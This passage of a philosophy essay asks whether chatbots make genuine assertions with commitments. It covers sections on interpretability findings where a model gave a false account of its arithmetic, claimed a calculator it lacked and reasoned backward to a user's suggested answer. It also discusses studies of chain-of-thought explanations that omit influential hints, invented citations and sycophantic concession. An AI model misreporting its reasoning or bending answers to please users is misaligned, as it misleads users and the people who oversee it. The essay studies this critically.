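Whether they do so *properly* is a separate question. The philosopher Fintan Mallory, whose view Williams and Bayne discuss, thinks that people who converse with chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop. Children playing with a cardboard box as a fire engine may properly shout at its driver to hurry up, even though it is only a box. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference in linguistic capacity between a chatbot and a calculator, when chatbots seem closer to human speakers in substance and not just in appearance. They may be right, but a chatbot with greater linguistic capacity than a calculator could still be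 a prop. It is more useful to ask whether the game has effects outside itself. Children don't rely on the cardboard engine to put out a real fire, whereas a user may cross town because of what a chatbot told him. This reliance counts against the make-believe view, but it doesn't establish commitment, since people also rely on clocks, which undertake no commitments.

If treating chatbots as committed is proper only because they are committed, the third premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. If it is proper because it is useful, the premise is too weak, since a chess player may find it useful to treat a program as wanting to protect its queen. The defender needs a standard that is stronger than usefulness but doesn't presuppose commitment. The natural place to look is in what people require of each other before they let someone take part in the practice of assertion.

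### Acknowledging commitments and keeping score

In Brandom's game, players acknowledge their own commitments and keep score of everyone else's, and a parrot does neither. If a speaker has to do both, the second premise needs amending, because whether the speaker can do both depends on more than how others treat it.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the human keeps score in a conversation with a language model. The human decides whether an output is correct, answers for the consequences of acting on it, and gives it whatever standing it has by taking it up or rejecting it. Fenoglio holds that more capable models won't change this, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge you, sanction you and make you bear the consequences when you lose an entitlement. Since this is a position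 and not an ability, he argues, no behaviour could prove that a system has it. He replies that experiments showing that models can report on some of their own internal states, or that groups of interacting models settle on shared conventions, establish facts about causes and patterns. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position.

However, Fenoglio also describes the position as a standing that humans confer by keeping score. If so, users who hold chatbots to their earlier statements already seem to be conferring it. He must explain why these users are mistaken, and he can't simply answer that chatbots don't occupy the position, since that is the point in dispute. If his reason is that chatbots don't keep score, he seems to be making a claim about their abilities after all, and people could test it.

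Chatbots appear to do some scorekeeping. If a chatbot answers the report of the locked doors by pointing out that last Monday was a public holiday, its reply assesses what the user was entitled to conclude. Scorekeeping of this kind is also easier than reasoning about other people's mental states. Williams and Bayne report that detailed studies, all from 2024 or earlier, found language models brittle at such reasoning. But a scorekeeper mainly has to track what people have said and what follows from it, and the software gives the chatbot a transcript.

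A critic can answer that producing a sentence that assesses someone isn't the same as assessing them. Leighton makes this distinction by separating *norm-sensitive* from *norm-responsible* speakers. A norm-sensitive system follows and adjusts to norms through learned patterns, while a norm-responsible agent also recognises the norms as binding on it. Leighton thinks current models are fully norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible at all, and calls their statements "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as commitments in a conversation without being commitments in the full sense. If someone tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, it apologises and gives the right answer, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation with the same person. Leighton takes this to show that the model hadn't really revised anything.

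The Canberra case is weaker than it looks, because a man with severe amnesia may also repeat a mistake he took back an hour ago, even though his retraction was real. Leighton's more basic point is that responsibility requires self-consciousness, an awareness of oneself as someone who has made a claim and might have made a different one. This view is respectable, but anyone who adopts it gives up the second premise, since self-consciousness is clearly an inner state.

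Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He is reluctant to rule out chatbots as speakers for lack of intentions, because scientists and philosophers have also criticised belief and intention as explanations of human behaviour, and because training and instructions arguably give chatbots goals of a sort. He therefore starts from Brandom's game and concludes that a speaker must care how others assess his contributions and take part in assessing theirs. In informal tests, Piwek asked chatbots for the product of two large numbers and then challenged the answer. Google's Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't, while ChatGPT always offered to recompute. Piwek thought both responses appropriate for a machine but unlike those of a speaker who cares about the conversation.

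These were 2024 models, and a careful person might also recompute a long multiplication. Piwek's use of the word "care" is more interesting. If caring is a feeling, the account relies on psychology, which it was meant to avoid. If caring only means that others' assessments systematically affect what the speaker says next, chatbots may qualify, perhaps even the ones that conceded every time.

The second premise can be read in two ways. If undertaking a commitment requires only that a speaker do what scorekeepers do, the premise still allows mindless speakers, and whether chatbots qualify depends on how well they do it. If it requires an awareness of being bound, the argument fails unless chatbots have such awareness. Brandom's definition of undertaking doesn't mention awareness, and the clerk who didn't know about the city takeover had a commitment he would have denied. But he could have come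 to acknowledge it, so the example doesn't show that a speaker could undertake commitments without being able to acknowledge them.

### Matching a pattern and following a rule

Another objection starts from Brandom's own work. In *Making It Explicit* he rejects what he calls *regularism*, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way.

Suppose a pupil has to continue a series of numbers by adding two, and writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 11. We say that he went wrong at the last step. But what he wrote fits a different pattern, "add two until you reach eight, then add three". Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns, and whatever the pupil writes next will fit some of them. If following a rule only meant fitting a pattern, nobody could ever make a mistake. Something other than the pupil's behaviour has to settle which pattern is the right one.

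A pupil who has the rule "add two" in his head or on a card still has to apply it, and he might apply it wrongly. If he needs another rule to tell him how to apply the first, he will need a third rule for the second, and so on without end. Brandom draws on Wittgenstein for this argument and concludes that rules depend on social practices in which people treat what someone does as correct or incorrect.

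Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, argues that the ability to draw inferences isn't enough to make a language model a language user. Computers can draw conclusions from premises and work out which sentences contradict each other, so they may seem to have mastered the inferences that, for Brandom, give words their meaning. But Sambrotta argues that this describes only how computers are disposed to behave, whereas meaning depends on norms by which speakers bind themselves. On this view, machines would have to be responsible for their output to count as language users, and we would have to be able to hold them responsible for it.

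Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, endorses an argument that chatbots only simulate assertion. According to this argument, they offer reasons, answer challenges and withdraw claims, but they respond to a different kind of norm, the statistics of which words occur together. Sambrotta proposes to call the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the outward form of assertion without the commitment that normally comes with it.

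Much depends here on how one describes the training. In the common method that Arai and Tsugawa set out, people compare two replies to the same prompt *x* and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives each reply a score *r*. Its error for the pair is

−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋))

where *y*₊ is the reply that people preferred, *y*₋ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred reply scores two points higher, the error is about 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the error is about 2.13. After adjusting the reward model to make such errors small, the developers train the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

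Training on human feedback starts with people judging which of two replies is better and produces a network that tends to give replies of the better kind. Arai and Tsugawa take this training as a source of norms for models, while Sambrotta considers it calibration. Parents who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, but nobody treats the reward model's arithmetic that way.

This contrast has some merit. Correcting a child involves both talking to the child and changing how the child speaks later, but with a chatbot the two can happen separately. A rater who marks a reply as worse changes the network without talking to it, and a user who says "That's wrong, the doors were locked" is talking to the chatbot but doesn't change the network. Still, the user's objection does affect what the chatbot outputs for the rest of the session, and it is hard to see why a norm could bind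 a speaker only if each correction changed that speaker permanently.

The bigger problem for the objection is that its two parts don't fit together well. If Brandom is right, regularities are never enough for rule-following, whether they are in the firing of human neurons or in a network's statistics. Humans follow rules because of the practice they belong to. Sambrotta (2023) accepts this, and takes from Wittgenstein the idea that not even God could find out whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. But then finding only statistics inside a model can't show that it isn't following a rule. The argument against regularism shows only that matching the pattern of assertion isn't sufficient for a chatbot to have commitments. To show that chatbots have none, Sambrotta has to rely on the claim that they are not answerable to anyone, and the statistics are irrelevant to that claim.

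Inferentialists, as Brandom's followers are called, disagree about what follows from this. Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the kind of awareness that animals have, from *sapience*, the grasp of concepts. Sambrotta notes that most people think sapience requires sentience, but that some recent proposals allow sapience without it. Under such a proposal, a machine that feels nothing could still be a full player in Brandom's game. Sambrotta is more cautious and insists that, either way, sapience requires accountability, which today's models lack.

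### Whether a developer can make the rule

Perhaps the company that trains a chatbot can place it under a norm. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec, each setting out how the company wants its models to behave. Such a document could include a rule that the model must never sincerely assert what it takes to be false, though it may write fiction or argue a side on request.

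Writing the rule down isn't enough, for the same reason that the pupil's card wasn't. The text can't determine by itself how it applies to a new case, even if the software puts it in the context window at every turn. Training the model until it conforms isn't enough either, since that produces only a regularity. But the company has used the rule to say which pattern it wants, so there is an answer to which outputs are errors, which the pupil's behaviour alone could not provide.

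A company's specification for a model doesn't by itself give the model duties. A kettle has a specification too, and if it fails to switch off, it is defective, but the duty to make it work belonged to the manufacturer. A rule about *sincere assertions* also applies only to something that makes them, so the company can't turn a model's outputs into assertions by making rules about assertions.

Publishing the rule may do more, because users who know about it have a reason to treat the chatbot's factual replies as sincere, beyond the habit of talking to machines as if they were people. They also have grounds for complaint if the replies are careless. This supports the premise that users *properly* treat chatbots as committed, but it also makes the company an obvious target for the complaint. Leighton thinks all responsibility for a model's outputs belongs to its developers, deployers and users.

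Even for people, the commitment to the hearer comes from telling the hearer something, not from a rule-maker's authority. If a tourist office instructs its clerk to give accurate opening hours, a careless clerk fails his employer. But the visitor also has a claim on him because he told her that the museum was open, and she would have that claim even if the office had no such rule.

### Proto-assertion

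Williams and Bayne think both sides have assumed that a speaker either can assert or can't. They compare assertion to walking. A child who manages a few hesitant steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker, and a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is in a similar position with assertion. Her understanding of the word is partial and perhaps confused. She isn't much concerned about her reputation for accuracy, but she can learn when an adult tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call what she does *proto-assertion* because she has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only in part. They think chatbots proto-assert too.

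Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots may have, to a degree, some of the mental states that assertion is thought to require. This differs from the argument without minds, which denies that assertion requires such states. A model trained only on text may partly grasp "red" through its connections with other words, much as a blind person can. On belief, they cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the experimenters shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. Todd and colleagues found internal states that stand for tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, and could trigger or interrupt a task by manipulating them. Williams and Bayne suggest that such states may play part of the role of intentions.

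Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, object that speech acts such as promising, asserting, appointing and betting don't come in degrees, because they are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne answer that the capacities behind assertion develop piecemeal, so they find it more attractive to suppose that assertion does too.

That answer isn't enough by itself, because the capacities for being a treasurer also develop gradually, yet the appointment is all or nothing. A commitment theory has a better answer. A commitment has several parts, and a speaker can have some without the others, as Marsili's cases of the dinner guest and the debater show. Adults ask the toddler what she saw and correct her when she is wrong, but they don't blame her if it turns out that she spent the day at the park. They hold her to part of what they would hold an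 adult to. This is neither vague nor a matter of degree, and "proto-assertion" is a reasonable name for it.

Sambrotta rejects the category for chatbots because it presupposes that they are partly sensitive to the norms of inference, whereas he thinks they respond to an entirely different kind of norm. His objection has the same weakness as the argument from statistics. The category might also be too broad. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints has some features of an asserter, though Williams and Bayne can reply that it never explains or defends a reading.

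They also don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in detail, and the two differ in ways that matter for commitment. Unlike the toddler, who can't give any reasons for her claim, a chatbot can give a page of them for its claim about the museum. But adults correct the toddler partly because the same child will be speaking next week, and they expect to hold her to more as she grows. A chatbot corrected on Saturday may have no record of the correction on Sunday.

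## Whether a model's justifications answer a challenge

A chatbot that has told a user that the museum opens on Mondays will usually have a reply ready when he asks how it knows. It may point to the published hours, as a clerk at the tourist office would. Such a reply can do three things, and it may do one of them without the others:

- **Support.** The reply gives a reason that makes the claim likely or certain. Published hours are good evidence no matter who mentions them.
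- **Self-report.** The reply tells the hearer what led the speaker to the claim. The clerk looked at the hours this morning, and that is why he said "open".
- **Dependence.** The reply shows that the claim would change if the reason failed. If the hours turned out to be last year's, the clerk would stop saying that the museum is open, or at least sound less sure.

Suppose the clerk knows that the museum is open on Mondays only because his sister, who works there, told him, but he cites the published hours because a visitor can check them. The hours support his claim, but they aren't why he believes it. If the visitor finds that the hours are out of date, the clerk will still say that the museum is open, because he was relying on his sister. A clerk who admits that he dreamt it, on the other hand, reports honestly why he believes the claim but gives no support for it.

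### What the duty to justify demands

If a challenged speaker defends his claim by deriving it from other claims, Brandom's account requires only that the derivation support the claim, whether or not he went through the inference before he spoke. If his entitlement comes instead from what he observed or was told, the account requires his report of that to be true. "I saw people going in last Monday" defends the claim only if he did see them, and "the museum told me" only if the museum did tell him.

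Muhammad, drawing on Brandom, describes giving a reason as a move that changes what someone is committed or entitled to, and that holds up when others challenge it with incompatible claims. On this view, a speaker whose claim depends on a reason owes a response if that reason fails. If the clerk's only reason was the published hours and they turn out to be out of date, he is no longer entitled to his claim and must find another reason or withdraw it. If he does neither, he is at fault.

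MacFarlane's duty to justify a claim does not require the speaker to have had the justification in mind when he spoke. A clerk who guessed the opening hours, and looked them up only when a visitor challenged him, could still meet this duty. Whether the claim depends on its justification matters for MacFarlane's separate duty to withdraw a claim that someone has shown to be untrue.

So neither philosopher holds that answering a challenge always requires a true self-report. But an explanation is usually an assertion too. Someone who says "I looked at the hours this morning" commits himself to having looked. He can give a good reason for his claim about the museum and, in the same sentence, assert something false about himself.

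### A correct sum and a false account of it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, reports a clear case of this. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then drew graphs estimating which features had contributed to a given output.

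For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method children learn at school, but the graph showed a different one. They also traced the answer within this longer conversation, in case the model had computed it differently there, and found the same features.

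Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, suggests why the two differ. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do sums without such a guide. The research method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. But there is other evidence that the last-digit features affect the model's output. One of them was also active when the model filled in the year of a journal citation as 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the year changed to 1998.

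The model's reply supports its answer very well, because the carrying method proves that the sum is 95. If the duty to justify requires only support, the model has met it. But the reply is false as a report of how the model reached the answer, and it would misinform a user who wanted to know how language models do arithmetic.

A harder problem from the same research tells us more about dependence than the sum, where the schoolbook method can't fail. It required the cosine of 23423, which the model couldn't compute directly. In one version, the model claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be 0.8 to reach 4, and the model gave 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's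 suggested answer, the model consistently produced steps that led to the new one. In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, whatever answer the user suggested, the model worked out that the square root of 64 is 8.

In the cosine problem, the reason depended on the conclusion. The answer came from the user's own suggestion, so if he checks the cosine and finds it wrong, he refutes the stated reason without challenging the source of the answer. This is worse than the false report about carrying, because the steps appear to support the answer but don't.

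### How often explanations leave out what mattered

Tracing features takes hours for even a short prompt, so most researchers use a quicker test. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint made the difference, and the researchers check whether the model mentions it in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

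The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They attributed an answer to a supposed expert, or arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models changed their answers to match, but their explanations never mentioned the expert or the pattern.

Those models weren't trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six types of hint to test two models that were. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, led a model to exploit hints more often, the model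 mentioned them in under 2 per cent of cases.

Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), whose work Young also describes, found that models' reasoning was frequently unfaithful without them too.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. At least one developer has done much better since the low figures from 2025, so those figures aren't a fixed property of language models.

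In a keyword search of the same runs, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in their output. That may overstate the case, because the reasoning text is also output, and a final answer may omit the influence merely because it is short. But many users read only the final answer, which usually does not mention the influence.

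These percentages are also less exact than they look. In earlier work, Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experimenters also scored reasoning that nobody had questioned. A model that doesn't mention a hint in its reasoning might still admit the hint's influence when a user asks directly, which is the situation that matters for the duty to justify.

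### Explanations that help people predict

A different test gives more favourable results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of people or situations and asked for a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision in a case that differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. There were 7,000 such pairs of cases.

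The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, or one third. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11 and 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This is the best evidence here that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks, and that their explanations convey it.

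Being able to predict a model's answers from its explanations isn't evidence that the explanations describe the process correctly. Someone who believed a model's explanation that it adds by carrying the one would predict that it answers 94 to 36 + 58, and would probably be right even if the model added some other way. Prediction comes closer to testing whether a decision depends on the things mentioned in the explanation, because it involves checking whether the decision changes when they change.

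Some explanations fail this test badly. Mayne and colleagues list rates for ten models, whose explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases. In one traffic dilemma, driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, killing the men. Its decision therefore didn't depend on the principle, though the principle may be a respectable reason for driving on. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

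The wider results don't fit well with the idea that the models were hiding a bias, although it is natural to suspect this in this dilemma. When the task was to predict someone's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

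### Whether such reasons can discharge the duty

A sceptic can turn the evidence into an argument:

1. "How do you know?" asks a speaker to show that he is entitled to his claim.
2. What entitles a speaker to a claim is whatever his claim actually rests on.
3. A model's explanations don't reliably report what its claims rest on.
4. So a model's explanations don't reliably show that it is entitled to its claims.

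The third premise is true of many models, but it depends on measurements that vary widely and may improve. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, offers an objection that wouldn't depend on them. He draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a speaker claims that what he says is true, that it is appropriate, and that he means it. The first claim relies on the speaker's relation to the natural world, the second on his relation to a shared social world, and the third on his relation to his own inner life. Monti argues that a chatbot has none of these relations, so we understand its reasons only "as if" an author had them.

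In the museum case, this argument would also count against the clerk, who may never have been near the museum on a Monday. He read the hours on a page, and the chatbot's software may have put the same page in its context window. If reading the page links the clerk closely enough to the world, Monti needs to explain why having it in the context window doesn't do the same for the chatbot. Monti could reply that the clerk has experienced museums and Mondays, but that objection is about what the chatbot understands, and the page is still good evidence about the hours.

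Defenders of chatbots often reply that people make up explanations too. A birdwatcher who recognises a goldfinch at a glance may cite the yellow on its wing when asked how she knew, without knowing whether that was what she noticed. If the second premise disqualifies the model that described carrying, it may disqualify her as well. Monti answers that people often fail to explain themselves but aren't "structurally incapable" of it. This contrast is doubtful, because on the square root problem the model's account of its steps matched what the researchers found inside it.

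Muhammad has a better answer to the comparison. Other people can hold a person to what she said and treat her revision as binding from then on, so her failures occur within a practice that can repair them. This shifts the discussion from how explanations arise to what happens to them afterwards. But then the model would be disqualified if it can't take part in the repair, even if all its explanations were accurate, and a false self-report is no longer the reason.

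The other reply rejects the second premise and holds that entitlement rests on public reasons, whatever their origin. A mathematician may guess a theorem years before finding a proof, and nobody rejects the proof because it wasn't what convinced her. This view fits Brandom's treatment of derivations and MacFarlane's duty to justify. It also gives the right result in the 36 + 59 case, because the carrying method is a public reason that the user can work through himself.

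This kind of reply works only when the user can check it himself. "I used a calculator" gives him nothing to inspect. It supports the answer only if the chatbot did use one, and it didn't. Even a successful reply has a drawback, because once the user has checked the sum, he no longer needs the chatbot's word for it. People usually ask an informant because they can't or don't want to check for themselves.

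### A citation with the wrong author

Citations test both replies because a citation points to a reason without containing it. In the Transformer Circuits Thread paper, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper by him. In this model, features that lead it to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to do this, although the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers weakened the familiarity features, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. Anthropic says that in such errors, the model usually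 produces a plausible answer once it has to give one.

Suppose a user doubts a claim and the chatbot backs it with a citation of this kind. The appeal to public reasons can't defend this response, because a user who follows the citation won't find what the chatbot said was there. Someone who cites a source is deferring to it, and on Brandom's account deference works only if the source made the claim. People misremember references too, but when they do, they also fail to answer the challenge.

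A search exposes an invented title, but a hasty check misses a real paper credited to the wrong author or a real page that doesn't support the claim. Muhammad cites a 2025 *Washington Post* report about attorneys who drew warnings from judges for putting AI-generated fake cases in their court filings. A fake case doesn't help the client, however well written the brief is, because a court can't follow a precedent that doesn't exist.

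A genuine citation can answer a challenge even if the model didn't use it to make the claim. If a chatbot says from its weights alone that a museum opens on Mondays, and then finds the museum's own page confirming this, the page gives the user all the support he needs. The chatbot could truthfully say "The museum's website lists Monday," but not "I got it from the museum's website." Most users wouldn't notice the difference.

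### A reason that gives way

The user may also show that the chatbot's reason is bad. Say he points out that the published hours are from last year, and the chatbot agrees but adds that most museums in the city open on Mondays anyway. This is fine in itself, since people often have several reasons for a claim, and a clerk who loses one may properly fall back on another. It becomes suspicious if the chatbot keeps the claim after every reason it offers has been refuted. One conversation will rarely settle whether it would, which is why experimenters vary the case and see whether the answer changes.

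Muhammad's November 2025 exchange with Claude Sonnet about AI boyfriends and girlfriends is a small example. The model had recommended regulation over a ban, arguing that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that the programs can bring "genuine comfort" to lonely people. Muhammad challenged both reasons.

He first had the model reconsider in terms such as "manipulative targeting". It accepted that companies might exploit lonely users for profit, but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media without banning it. Muhammad objects that if companies are manipulating people's choices, the appeal to free choice supports the conclusion less than it did before. The comparison with social media doesn't make up for this unless something explains why exploitation there calls only for regulation. The criticism is fair, because the model accepted a point that weakened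 one of its reasons and changed nothing that depended on that reason.

Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. The model acknowledged the conflict and said that a ban would become more defensible if the harms were severe and widespread. He complains that it never said in its own voice that its claim about comfort had been false. This seems too strict, because the studies were hypothetical, so a conditional answer was appropriate, and something can comfort people while harming them in the long run, as alcohol does. The model's answer suggests that its opposition to a ban depended at least partly on the benefits it had cited. Whether it should also have withdrawn the claim about comfort is a question about retraction.

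### Speaking only with a certificate

If after-the-fact explanations are unreliable, a developer could require a justification before the model makes a claim. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes this for high-stakes uses such as elections, medical triage and credit decisions. In these uses, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that outsiders can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give the reason. Jülich takes the idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it. Brouwer wouldn't even assert that the digit 7 either does or doesn't occur infinitely often in π, because nobody has shown which is true.

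A certificate has a public part and an internal part. The public part lists the records that bear on the claim, with their date, origin and scope. The internal part shows that the system's own calculation comes out clearly on one side. The system gives the evidence a score between 0 and 1 and computes a lower bound *ℓ* and an upper bound *u* for that score. An institution sets a threshold *τ* in advance. Then the status is

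- *Asserted* if *ℓ* ≥ *τ*
- *Denied* if *u* < *τ*
- *Undetermined* in all other cases

In Jülich's example, a newspaper accuses an invented minister of leasing oil reserves in return for favours. The threshold for asserting the charge is 0.7. After the first reports, the bounds are 0.42 and 0.81, so the system does not state whether he is corrupt and gives as its reason that no investigation has finished. After a congressional committee publishes documents and sworn testimony, the bounds rise to 0.76 and 0.84. Both are now above the threshold, and the system may assert the charge with the certificate attached.

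This arrangement ensures both that a claim has support and that the assertion depends on that support, because the model can't assert the claim without the certificate. The model doesn't have to report how it came up with its draft, and no such report is needed if entitlement rests on public reasons. A made-up citation would fail the check on origin. Such checks already exist for some claims. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, accepts a model's step only if the step is valid, however the model arrived at it.

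Jülich calls the rule an algorithmic equivalent of Brandom's rules for human speakers, but it is much stricter. Brandom treats a speaker as entitled by default until someone challenges him, while Jülich's rule requires the system to establish its entitlement before it speaks. Bounds of 0.55 and 0.65 would produce the word "Denied". They show only that the evidence against the minister falls short of the standard, but a reader could easily take the word to mean that he is innocent. The bounds also limit only the error in computing the score. If the score is a poor measure of the evidence, a valid certificate will make a bad judgement look authoritative, and Jülich accepts that certification doesn't guarantee truth.

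The main drawback is that the system leaves some questions unanswered, and the number grows quickly as the bounds get wider. With bounds as far apart as in the minister's first case, the system has to abstain whenever the midpoint lies between about 0.51 and 0.89, while the narrower bounds of the second case shrink that range to between 0.66 and 0.74. Narrow bounds are hard to get in large networks, where the strictest methods produce bounds too wide to decide anything. Jülich suggests statistical substitutes and a separate checking program around an ordinary language model, but he hasn't built the system or measured how often it would abstain.

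Jülich argues that some abstention is unavoidable, because a system that always answered yes or no with a valid certificate would need a method for deciding every case in its scope, and for most real questions nobody has one. A company could reduce abstentions by narrowing the scope, or increase them by allowing too little computing time, so he wants these settings fixed in advance and open to outside audit. He also warns that people who are poorly represented in the data may get "Undetermined" more often, and so may wait longer for a loan or a benefit. Users who tire of this answer may go back to a chatbot that answers everything.

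## Retraction and giving way under pressure

A speaker who loses his reasons for a claim may have to retract it, so it matters whether a chatbot has retracted a claim or only produced something that resembles a retraction.

### Five replies about Monday

Suppose a chatbot has told a user that the museum is open on Mondays and has added a Monday visit to his plan for the week. Its later output could affect that claim in several ways.

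| Act | What the chatbot outputs | What happens to the claim about Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | "I said the museum opens on Mondays. I take that back." | The chatbot withdraws it and puts nothing in its place |
| Correction | "I was wrong about Monday. The museum is closed then." | The chatbot withdraws it and makes a new claim |
| Contradiction | "Most places are open on Mondays, but the museum is closed." | It still stands, next to a claim that rules it out |
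| Apology | "I'm sorry for the confusion about the museum." | It still stands |
| Silent replacement | "Monday: old town. Tuesday: museum." (in a new version of the plan) | It disappears from the plan, but the chatbot never withdraws it |

After a contradiction, an apology or a silent replacement, users have to work out for themselves whether the claim still holds. Silent replacement is the easiest to miss, since they would have to compare the two plans to notice it.

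A speaker properly retracts a claim only if someone has shown it to be untrue, which on MacFarlane's account obliges him to withdraw it, or if he has lost his entitlement to it. He must also mark the claim as withdrawn, so that hearers know what to remove from the score. *Features as Rewards* (2026) grades models by a similar standard, giving credit for a retraction only if the model identifies the specific error. Withdrawing the wrong statement counts as an incorrect retraction, and hedging or repeating the claim counts as no retraction.

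A speaker who retracts a claim without a good reason has still retracted it. For example, a nervous clerk who says "I take it back" about a true claim has retracted it, though he shouldn't have.

### False answers that models could have caught

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models withdraw a false answer when nobody has objected to it. They used two sets of questions that tend to produce false answers. In one set, the model has to name a person with a certain profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. In the other, it receives the name of a celebrity's lesser-known parent and has to name one of that parent's children.

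For each of three small models, Yang and Jia collected answers and then, in separate sessions, asked the model about the people it had named. If it had offered Hillary Clinton as the politician, they asked it where she was born. They kept a false answer only if the model's replies to these follow-up questions contradicted it, so the model had the information it needed to notice the mistake. They then placed the answer at the start of the model's reply, let the model continue, and had a larger model judge whether it acknowledged the error. The main measure is recall:

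recall = false answers retracted / all false answers

Llama3.1-8B had the highest recall, 25.8 per cent on professions and birthplaces and 14.8 per cent on celebrities. Qwen2.5-7B reached 11.2 and 2.9 per cent, and Olmo2-7B 13.2 and 1.5 per cent. Even these figures may be generous. One of the examples that guided the judge asks for a football manager born in Sydney, and it counts the answer "Guus Hiddink, born in Melbourne, Australia (near Sydney, Australia)" as a retraction. That reply reveals a mismatch, but it doesn't take back the name. (Hiddink was in fact born in the Netherlands.)

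To find out why the models retracted so little, Yang and Jia trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on 2,400 answers, half of them false, to general-knowledge questions from other sources. On the new questions, the probe was poor at telling true answers from false ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that the probe detects a momentary belief, meaning that the model treats the false answer as true while producing it, even though it would get the facts right if asked about them directly. Uncertainty doesn't explain the pattern, since measures of it, such as how much a model's answers vary between attempts, predicted retraction barely better than chance.

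They then changed this internal state directly. For each layer they took the average activity after true answers, *h*⁺, and after false answers, *h*⁻, and computed the difference:

*v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻

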